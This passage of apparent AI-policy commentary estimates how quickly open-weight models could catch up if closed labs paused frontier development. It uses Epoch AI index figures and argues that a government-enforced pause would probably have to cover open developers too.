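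A pause by all the leading closed labs would matter much more. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Anthropic "hit the brakes on its next model" in early December, but gives no details. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed by 8 points in the first months of 2026, and the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year. If every closed lab stopped and open models kept improving at that rate, open models would catch up in about seven months. It would probably take longer, because open-model developers would have no new closed models to copy or distil.

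No closed lab has much reason to wait that long while its competitors carry on. Governments could force them all to stop, but an agreement covering only closed labs would let Moonshot or Amazon take the lead, so it would probably cover open developers too.
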